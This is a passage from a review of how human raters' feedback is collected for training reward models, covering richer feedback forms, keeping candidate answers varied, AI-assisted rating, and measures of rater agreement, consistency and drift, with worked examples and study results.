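CH-Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on these pairs, and four people compared its answers with those of models trained in other ways. Its Elo rating was 1,634, against 1,465 for a model trained on plain comparisons and 1,383 for the original model. A 169-point lead over the model trained on plain comparisons means winning about 73 per cent of the time. The lead is uncertain in the human judgments, with a plausible range of 4 to 247 points, but it was larger and clearer when an AI judged the answers.

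The number of pairs contributed little to the improvement. A model trained on one pair per answer, the original and the fully revised version, reached 1,612. The clear contrast between the two versions was probably more useful than the extra examples. But no experiment had the model revise its answers without human marks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the raters and how much from the rewriting.

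*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets a rater comparing robot clips mark the moments in each clip that decided the comparison. The method estimates which moments most affect the reward model's score and adds a penalty to the training loss when these differ from the marked ones. A second penalty encourages the model to rely on only a few moments. Learning was faster in simulations, but a program supplied the marks, so the experiments do not show how long people would take to mark the clips or how accurate they would be.

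### Choosing the form of each query

If some forms are informative and others cheap, a program could switch between them. The method of Anand and Saisubramanian first groups similar situations and asks more questions about groups where earlier answers showed the robot to be wrong. It then picks one of several forms, such as approving an action, correcting it or choosing the safer of two. The choice depends on how well the form has worked so far, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer. A bonus encourages the program to try neglected forms:

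$$\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f}}$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds and $n_f$ is how often the person has answered in form $f$. After 20 rounds, a form answered twice gets a bonus of 1.22 and one answered ten times gets 0.55.

In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. Corrections were the most effective single form of feedback but required constant supervision. Combining forms usually helped, though the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in a task with vases, which is a reason to let the program adapt the order instead of fixing it in advance. The experiments assumed that people answer accurately in every form and that the program knows how much effort each form takes.

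### Showing raters an AI's work

Some outputs are hard to judge whatever form the feedback takes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters completed only about 14 judgments an hour on the harder sentences. An AI assistant could do some of the searching, but raters might copy its mistakes.

The AI checker was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot, and individual raters were right on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Jain and colleagues gave these sentences to raters and tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group.

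Showing only the AI's search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI's own verdict was right, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5 per cent without help and 64.0 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them.

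When the AI judged the cases where its confidence was high and raters who saw the evidence judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the raters had no help. With practice, unaided raters improved to 82.7 per cent on the full set in a later round. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

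Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, and only the first gain was statistically significant. Splitting questions into parts and giving people the uncertain ones helped with long documents and factual research, but not with detecting deception, where the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

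Written critiques have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an AI critic from 2024, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. If raters mostly adopt an assistant's correct answers, their labels add little to the assistant's own. If they also adopt its errors, several raters will make the same mistake, and neither a majority vote nor a reliability estimate will detect it. Engineers can check for this by including queries they know the assistant gets wrong and comparing raters who see its help with raters who don't.

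## Keeping the candidates shown to raters different from one another

Raters can choose only among the outputs they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Suppose 4 per cent of the chatbot's answers are religious. If a program draws two answers at random for each query, only about 77 queries in 1,000 will compare a religious answer with a secular one. The rest give the reward model no information about which of the two raters prefer. If training then cuts the share of religious answers to 1 per cent, only about 20 of the next 1,000 queries will include such a pair, so raters who want religious answers will have even fewer chances to choose them over secular ones.

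A pair of answers, a batch of queries or a whole training run can lack variety. A pair lacks it when both answers are secular. A batch lacks it when all the queries are about grief, even if each compares a religious answer with a secular one. A training run lacks it when the learner never reaches some situations. For example, a robot that cannot stand up produces no clips of walking, so raters will not see any, however the clips are chosen.

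### Varied behaviour before the first query

An untrained robot mostly twitches, so a rater comparing two clips of it has little basis for choosing between them. *PEBBLE* (2021), which introduced the learning method used in B-Pref, therefore adds 10,000 steps of exploration before the first query, using no labels. The learner earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states, where a state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. The reward increases with the distance between the new state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. Suppose a robot has been at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres along a track, and $k$ is 2. Going back to 1 metre gives a distance of 1, while going to 10 metres gives a distance of 8.

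On the four-legged walking task, with 1,400 labels from an error-free simulated rater, exploration made learning faster and the final walking better. It also improved an updated version of the 2017 system on two of three tasks. The simulated rater is equally accurate on every pair, so these tests don't measure another likely benefit of exploration, that people can judge varied clips more reliably than clips of twitching. In a small test with human raters, a one-legged robot learned to backflip from 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017. But the raters were the researchers themselves. PEBBLE also differs from the 2017 system in several ways, so exploration may explain only part of the reduction in queries.

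Ibarz and colleagues used human demonstrations to make their Atari learners' early behaviour more varied. By imitating recordings of an expert player, the learners reached parts of a game that random play rarely reaches. Without demonstrations, learners made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, learners with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than learners with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. Across the nine games tested, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

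However, demonstrations helped a lot in only four games. They made no significant difference in most of the others and hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly. Demonstrations also taught the learner good moves directly, so more varied queries can explain only part of the gain.

Ibarz and colleagues also used the recordings to make labels without asking raters. They paired each early clip with a clip of the expert and labelled the expert's as better, which added two labels for every one that a rater gave in the first batch. This helped in the three games where exploration is hardest. Human raters also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the learner seemed to be heading in a particular direction, but the learner got stuck repeating fruitless movements.

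### Pairs that look different

The queries in a batch may be similar even when the learner's behaviour varies. *Coverage selection* spreads the batch out by adding one query at a time, each as far as possible from those already in it. If four clips lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on some scale of similarity and the batch starts with the one at 0, the rule adds the clip at 10 and then the one at 2. The rule ignores what the reward model has already learned, which may be why a rule of this kind did no better than random choice in B-Pref.

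*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the difference within each pair. It draws random pairs of robot-arm clips from the learner's stored experience and keeps the 30 per cent with the most movement, since a clip of an arm that barely moves gives a rater little to judge. For each remaining clip, it finds the line along which the gripper moved most. It then picks the pairs whose lines point in the most different directions.

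SENIOR also changes where the learner explores. It adds a reward for visiting a position $p$, based on the ratio

$$g(p)=\frac{f_{\text{preferred}}(p)}{f_{\text{visited}}(p)}$$

where $f_{\text{preferred}}$ measures how common the position is in the preference data and $f_{\text{visited}}$ how common it is in the learner's experience. A position three times as common in the first as in the second has a ratio of 3. PEBBLE's exploration rewards anything new, whereas this rule favours new behaviour of a kind that raters have liked.

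Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to PEBBLE and to another learning method, MRN, and tested the results on six simulated tasks such as opening a door. The table gives average success rates:

| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |
| Queries about recent behaviour only (Hu and colleagues) | 45% | 53% |

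On a door-locking task, MRN with SENIOR succeeded almost every time after 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. When the researchers removed either pair selection or the exploration reward, the learner still did better than with MRN alone. Pair selection mattered most for locking the door, while the exploration reward mattered most for pressing a handle.

Ni and colleagues argue that people would find such pairs easier to compare and so make fewer mistakes. Their experiments did not test this, because all the labels came from a program that knew the true reward. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels badly hurt performance on the two tasks where they tried it, so reducing human errors could be valuable.

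### Letting people steer a search

Researchers in *interactive evolution* have worked for much longer on keeping options varied. A program shows a person a panel of designs, such as pictures or robot behaviours. The person picks some, and the program mutates and combines them to make the next panel. Without a reward model, the picks directly decide which designs survive, so a few similar picks in a row can remove most of the alternatives.

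Yet people can find things this way that they could not have specified in advance. On the website Picbreeder, users start from a panel of 15 images and can continue from one another's results. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a picture of a skull that users evolved in 74 generations. An automated search with that picture as its explicit goal failed to reproduce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. The images that led to the skull did not look like skulls, so the automated search discarded them.

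*Novelty search* keeps such intermediate steps. It scores a design by its average distance from its nearest neighbours among current and earlier designs, much like PEBBLE's exploration reward, and ignores any goal. It can get lost in very large spaces, so Woolley and Stanley let people guide it. Six people evolved controllers for a simulated robot in two mazes full of dead ends. At each step, they picked promising behaviours from the screen and asked for ordinary offspring, a set of novel descendants or an automatic search for the goal. The table shows how many candidates each method tested, on average, before it found a solution:

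| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People guiding the search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for getting closer to the goal | 55,066 | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

People made only about 30 choices per solution, and asked for novel descendants more often than for anything else. They could see the whole maze, but that alone does not explain their lead, because they also beat the search rewarded for following the correct route. The experiment did not include people working without novelty search, so it is unclear how much the varied options contributed. The participants also knew about evolutionary algorithms beforehand.

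*Quality-diversity* methods look for good designs of many different kinds. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the possible designs into a grid and keeps the best design found in each cell. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) applies it to apartment floor plans, with a grid based on how compact the rooms are and how square their corners are. The user sees four plans from a small window of the grid and picks one. The window then moves to that plan, and the program breeds new plans from those in the window. A plan the user passes over stays in its cell unless the program finds a better one of the same kind, so the user can come back to it.

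Sfikas and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the four plans, using 12 simulated users. Taking the plans nearest the window's corners gave significantly more varied options than the other rules in 58 of 60 comparisons. But this rule won only 7 of 60 comparisons on how steadily each pick improved on the last, while three rules that spread the options less widely won 10 each and random choice won none. Spreading the options therefore helped the picks improve steadily, though not most when the spread was widest.

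Keeping the options near the last pick also has a drawback. After ten picks, the guided search had found plans that suited the users better on average, but for all 12 users it had filled less of the grid than an unguided search. When one simulated user reversed its preference after five picks, the guided search needed about five more picks to get close to the unguided one.

### Why a language model's answers are alike

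Raters may themselves contribute to the lack of variety in language models. According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Suppose raters' scores combine a response's real quality $r(y)$ with a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model would write it. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, training leads to

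$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes common responses more common, even among responses of equal quality. Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. Training squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the most common joke's share rises to 66 per cent. If a second round starts from the new model and raters' taste stays the same, it rises to 78 per cent. The chance that two random candidates are different jokes falls from 62 per cent to 50 after the first round and 36 after the second.

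To test for such a bonus, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters found the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so, because a typical response may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct one.

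Most studies of trained models find that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which, after such training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions on a truthfulness test. Some of this reduction is desirable, since many factual questions have one right answer. Training on example answers, which comes before preference training, has less predictable effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave models either less or more varied than the text they are meant to match.

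Drawing candidates from several models adds only a little variety in meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 open-ended prompts from each of 18 models. They measured differences in meaning with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Two answers to the same prompt were 0.10 apart on average if they came from the same model and 0.18 apart if they came from different models. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different prompts, were 0.90 apart. The models differed much more in wording, length, and how they opened and closed an answer than in meaning.

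Qiu and colleagues also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. The similarity among a single model's answers changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of those the answers became more alike. Different models, however, grew further apart on 14 of 21 measures. A team that draws all its candidates from the current learner may therefore get less varied candidates than it would have in 2024, and adding other models will mostly bring in new styles. The models' sizes and designs also changed over those years, so preference training may not be the only cause.

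### Drawing answers that differ

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes a language model's choice of each word more random. A temperature of $T$ raises every word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. But different words can express the same idea, and unlikely words are often wrong. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding that higher temperatures are weakly linked to novelty and more strongly to incoherence. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the range of values in the answers did not grow steadily as the temperature rose.

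Another option is to draw many answers and show raters the two least alike. The system of Asghari and colleagues similarly picks, from 16 responses, the two on which its ensemble disagrees most. Picking by similarity requires a good measure of it, and embeddings are only a rough one. In a study by Qiu and colleagues, eight people judged how similar 90 pairs of answers were. Embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with their judgments of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. Picking the least similar pair also fails if all the answers are alike.

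Candidates differ more when the model is asked for several at once. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends prompts such as a request for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. In creative writing, answers to such prompts were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers requested one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta applied the same idea to the candidates shown to raters. They first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers to each: two that reflected opposite values, a balanced one, and one that a Llama model had written by default. The values came from two scales used in international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from an emphasis on security to self-expression. People's scores on these scales varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts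 in English, they nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered.

When the researchers drew four answers separately from one model, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer, about what one would expect if 4 per cent of all answers were traditional. When they instead asked the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because one traditional answer in a set makes another less likely.

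They also tested whether the varied sets taught a learner more. They took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick whichever candidate best fitted a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained two Llama models on these choices. The fine-tuned learners beat their original versions only about half the time when the candidates were drawn separately, even if they came from 21 different models. They won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time when one model had written the candidates together. GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the learners, so its mistakes could inflate the win rates, but it did both jobs in every condition and the gap between conditions is large. The test shows that a learner can pick up one set of values from varied candidates, but not how well a reward model would capture a mixed population.

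### When different candidates teach little

Two candidates can differ so much that the answer is obvious. A fluent reply and a string of gibberish have almost nothing in common, and every rater will prefer the fluent one. By the information formula used in active selection, $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the responses, three kinds of pair compare as follows:

| Pair | Difference | $p$ | Information |
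| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-copies | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Very different, one clearly better | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Very different, about equally good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The lopsided pair provides four times as much information as the near-copies but far less than the last pair, which could be two equally well-written condolences, one religious and one secular.

The most different pair may also leave out the answer that most people want. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's average scores clustered around the balanced answer. If the raters had seen only the two extremes, most might have had to choose between answers they did not much like. Adding candidates for variety can also change which answer the reward model scores highest, as adding C did in the voting example with A, B and C.

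Another objection is that raters may spend time judging behaviour the learner will never show, as with the outdated clips Hu and colleagues warned about. SENIOR draws from the whole store of past clips, yet it did much better than Hu and colleagues' method in tests by Ni and colleagues, perhaps because its exploration reward leads the learner back to behaviour raters have seen and liked. Variety probably helps most when the learner can still move towards whatever raters choose. A language model that is strongly penalised for departing from its starting version may be unable to adopt an unusual answer, even if people clearly prefer it.

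Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers are deliberately different and the fourth is what a Llama model writes by default. Raters can therefore choose the default answer, and engineers can see how often they do. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so engineers can also see whether an unusual answer appeals to many people a little or to a few consistently.

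## How stable ratings are, and what fatigue and drift do to them

A rater who chooses a religious condolence over a secular one on Monday may choose the secular one on Thursday. Inconsistent answers can come from slips or differences in values, but they can also occur because the rater had no preference and picked something because the form required an answer.

Two measurements help to separate these cases. *Agreement* is how often different raters give the same answer to the same query, and *retest consistency* is how often one rater gives the same answer when asked again. Suppose all raters want the same thing, but each picks the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Two raters then match when both are right or both are wrong:

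$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

By the same calculation, one rater asked twice also gives the same answer 68 per cent of the time. So if agreement between raters is as high as retest consistency, the labels give no evidence that raters differ in what they want. If retest consistency is much higher, many of the disagreements come from raters who hold firm and different views. If both figures were near 50 per cent, the labels would contain almost no information about those pairs.

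### Correcting for chance

Raters who guess also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters gave their usual mix of answers at random. Suppose two raters check 100 responses for harm and agree on 84. If each calls half of the responses harmful, chance alone gives 50 per cent agreement, and kappa is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68. If each calls only ten harmful, chance gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. In the second case, the two raters flagged the same response only twice.

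Two people checked the test material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences. On 400 judgments about whether a preference applied to a situation, they agreed 99.25 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.985. On 200 comparisons, they agreed 99.5 per cent of the time, but kappa was zero. This extreme result occurs when one rater gives the same answer every time and the other departs from it once. There were too few exceptions to show whether the raters would recognise one, so the zero doesn't mean that they judged badly.

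*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people judged which of two research proposals written by language models was better. Alpha was only 0.238, which would mean raw agreement of about 62 per cent if both answers were equally common. Yet the ranking of the four models that wrote the proposals stayed the same whichever rater the researchers left out. Errors on single pairs can average out in a ranking of four systems, but a reward model has to score individual outputs.

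None of these measures can detect an error that all raters share. If everyone prefers the confident wrong answer, both agreement and retest consistency are perfect. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that AI judges can also score consistently while agreeing poorly with people. Two small language models each scored 300 responses three times. One gave identical scores for 97.3 per cent of the responses, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine people's and were 23 points too high on a scale of 100. The other gave identical scores for 92.3 per cent, with a correlation of 0.340.

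### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that engineers should check whether answers reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Later research showed that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, so that wording matters. A "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds:

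| Kind of answer | What happened | What engineers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion but had to answer | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the output, the task or the scale | Fix the instructions or screen the raters |
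| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it |

Engineers can test how stable ratings are by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the two responses, or asking about several items that involve the same value. An answer that changes over time suggests a non-attitude, one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference, and one that changes with the order suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts. These tests don't detect raters who consistently interpret the instructions in different ways, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean comforting. Interviews can reveal such differences.

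The researchers first looked in PRISM for cases where one person had scored similar exchanges at least 15 points apart out of 100. They found 136 among 683 candidates, or 20 per cent. Only 44 of the 136 involved the same prompt, response and model, so in many of the others the person may reasonably have scored different answers differently. In those 44, the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

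Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one constructed preference, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. In one artifact, the chatbot only repeated the user's sentence, and the rater scored the reply 47 and 1.

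These shares depend heavily on the researchers' judgment of what people can care about. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. But a careless click would look the same in the data, and raters may find a stock greeting fine at the start of a conversation and annoying later. The researchers also classified only inconsistent answers, so the shares do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

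In their second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of 281 cases, a person's two ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's "boron control systems" and 0 to a request for a plan that involved "manipulating boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown. Such gaps were much rarer (5 per cent) for a pair of questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, which people rated as almost harmless. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, but people rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9 per cent of 392 cases. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent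 and which were worse.

### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing the less consistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio of 1 means the scores vary as much within themes as across them, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

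The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The paper describes this as a 13-point shift from filtering, but if both halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Any change of raters will flip some close verdicts, so drawing from random halves would show how many of these flips are unrelated to consistency.

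A bigger problem is that the ratio does not measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one rater judges every prompt by its details, and scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and five violence prompts the same way. The ratio is slightly above 1, as if the rater had guessed, even if the rater would repeat all ten scores exactly. Another rater who gives every privacy prompt 60 and every violence prompt 100 has a ratio of zero and a much higher average. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between people who condemn whole topics and people who judge case by case.

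Filtering might also remove minorities. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, gender, age, income, politics, religion and other traits predicted the ratio among 97 raters, and found that they explained almost none of its variation. This is reassuring for large groups, but a sample of 97 includes few members of any small group. A rater's inconsistency also had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating, so permissive raters would lose the most influence, whatever their background. Asking everyone some of the same questions again a few weeks later would show whether this is justified. If permissive raters repeat their answers as reliably as strict ones, the filter is removing their opinions rather than unreliable ratings.

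Unlike reliability-weighted voting, a retest does not count an unusual but real view as an error. But a strict retest cutoff would exclude people whose preferences are real but weak. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, training on those choices can be reasonable.

Raters with no real preference affect the result most when they lean the same way. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters have a real preference, 20 for answer A and 10 for answer B, and the other 70 have none. If the 70 choose at random, A wins by about 55 to 45. If 60 per cent of them choose B because it is longer, B wins by 52 to 48. An "unsure" option would let them abstain, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering one. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

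### Agreement and retest figures

In *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 16 screened raters compared pairs of chatbot answers, and four of them judged each of the 1,752 pairs. A rater's choice matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from 59.5 per cent for general questions answered without a source text to 74.3 per cent for reasoning about numbers. Lyu and colleagues think people apply more varied standards to open-ended answers, which differ in content, detail and tone.

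*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4 per cent agreement between experts comparing research reports written by AI. Kappa was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and regulation, and 0.348 for the arts. A model trained on these labels can be more than 71.4 per cent accurate, although the paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound. If 80 per cent of raters prefer the same report in every pair, two raters agree 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority choice matches a rater 80 per cent of the time. In *HREF*, the best combination of automatic methods matched people's answers 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent agreement between people.

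*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists earlier studies that found agreement of 73 to 77 per cent on summaries, 63 per cent on whether responses were helpful and harmless, and 60 per cent on music. The paper warns against comparing these percentages between studies, because agreement depends on how different the outputs are, whether raters can declare a tie, and how carefully the researchers chose the raters.

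The retest evidence on preferences is much thinner. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time (51 of 75). The rate was 73.9 per cent (34 of 46) where they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6 per cent (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

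With only 75 repeats, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals. The researchers tested their reward model on only the strong preferences, though people changed even those about a quarter of the time.

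The table separates preferences from other judgments:

| Study | What people judged | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Preferences** | | | |
| Lyu and colleagues | Which chatbot answer is better | 1,752 pairs, four raters each | 67.0% agreement |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Which research report is better | 5,651 pairs, three experts each | 71.4% agreement |
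| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer to their own question is better | 75 repeats by ten people | 68.0% retest consistency |
| **Other judgments** | | | |
| *PairPref* | Whether a preference applies to a situation | 400 judgments | 99.25% agreement |
| Qiu and colleagues | How similar two answers are, from 1 to 5 | 24 repeats for each of three questions | 67 to 79% identical scores |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | How harmful two equivalent prompts are, from 0 to 100 | 281 pairs of ratings | 70.8% within 15 points |

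The retest figure for preferences is about the same as the figures for agreement between raters. If people comparing chatbot answers or research reports made the same choice again only 68 per cent of the time, their inconsistency alone could explain nearly all the disagreement between them. But the studies used different people and tasks, so this is only a possibility. To find out, researchers would have to measure agreement and retest consistency on the same pairs with the same raters.

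### Standards that move as the learner improves

A rater's standards may also change during training. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed live scores, on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, from 50 people who watched a learner play three simple video games for five or ten minutes each. Ji and Chen suspected that people first reward a learner for exploring and later expect it to go straight for the goal.

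To check this, they paired clips that looked alike but came from moments far apart in the session, and found that the same person often scored them very differently. This shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but not why. Each clip covered only three frames, so the rater may have been reacting to something just before the clip. The scores may also have been noisy throughout. Steadily falling scores for the same behaviour would have been better evidence of rising standards.

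Ji and Chen correct for drift by comparing only scores given within the same five seconds. Suppose a rater gives wandering 0.5 and moving towards the treasure 0.8 in the first minute, but gives them −0.1 and 0.2 in the ninth. A reward model trained on the raw scores learns that wandering early was better than moving towards the treasure late. Within each five-second window, though, moving towards the treasure always scores higher than wandering. Each window holds ten clips, which make 45 pairs, and the method treats very small differences in score as ties.

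With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, learners trained on these pairs did better in all three games than learners trained on the raw scores. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse in one game, though a version that combined everyone's reward models did well in all three. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which supports the idea that standards shift, but a slow change in attention or mood could have the same effect.

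Comparisons are unaffected when a rater becomes stricter or more lenient, but they still shift if the rater's priorities change. If someone favors exploration in the first hour of rating and speed in the third, the two sets of comparisons contradict each other, and engineers have to decide which to keep. The later set may be closer to what the person wants from a finished learner.

### The order of options and queries

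Raters may favour whichever option comes first, so Lyu and colleagues put the two answers in random order. Random order also makes this habit detectable, because a rater without it should choose the first answer about half the time. Such a rater would be very unlikely to choose the first answer in 240 of 400 queries (60 per cent) by chance. However, randomising does not restore the information lost when a rater chooses by position.

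The order in which items are presented may affect ratings of audio more than ratings of text, because a listener cannot glance back at the first recording while judging the second. *Same Words, Different Judgments* notes that people have to take in speech in sequence, which is more demanding than reading.

The order of queries can also affect raters' answers, since a mediocre response may look good after several terrible ones. Showing each rater the queries in a different random order spreads this effect over all the outputs. This is easy with a finished batch but harder when raters label outputs throughout training, because every rater then sees the learner's early mistakes before its later successes.

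### How much fatigue matters

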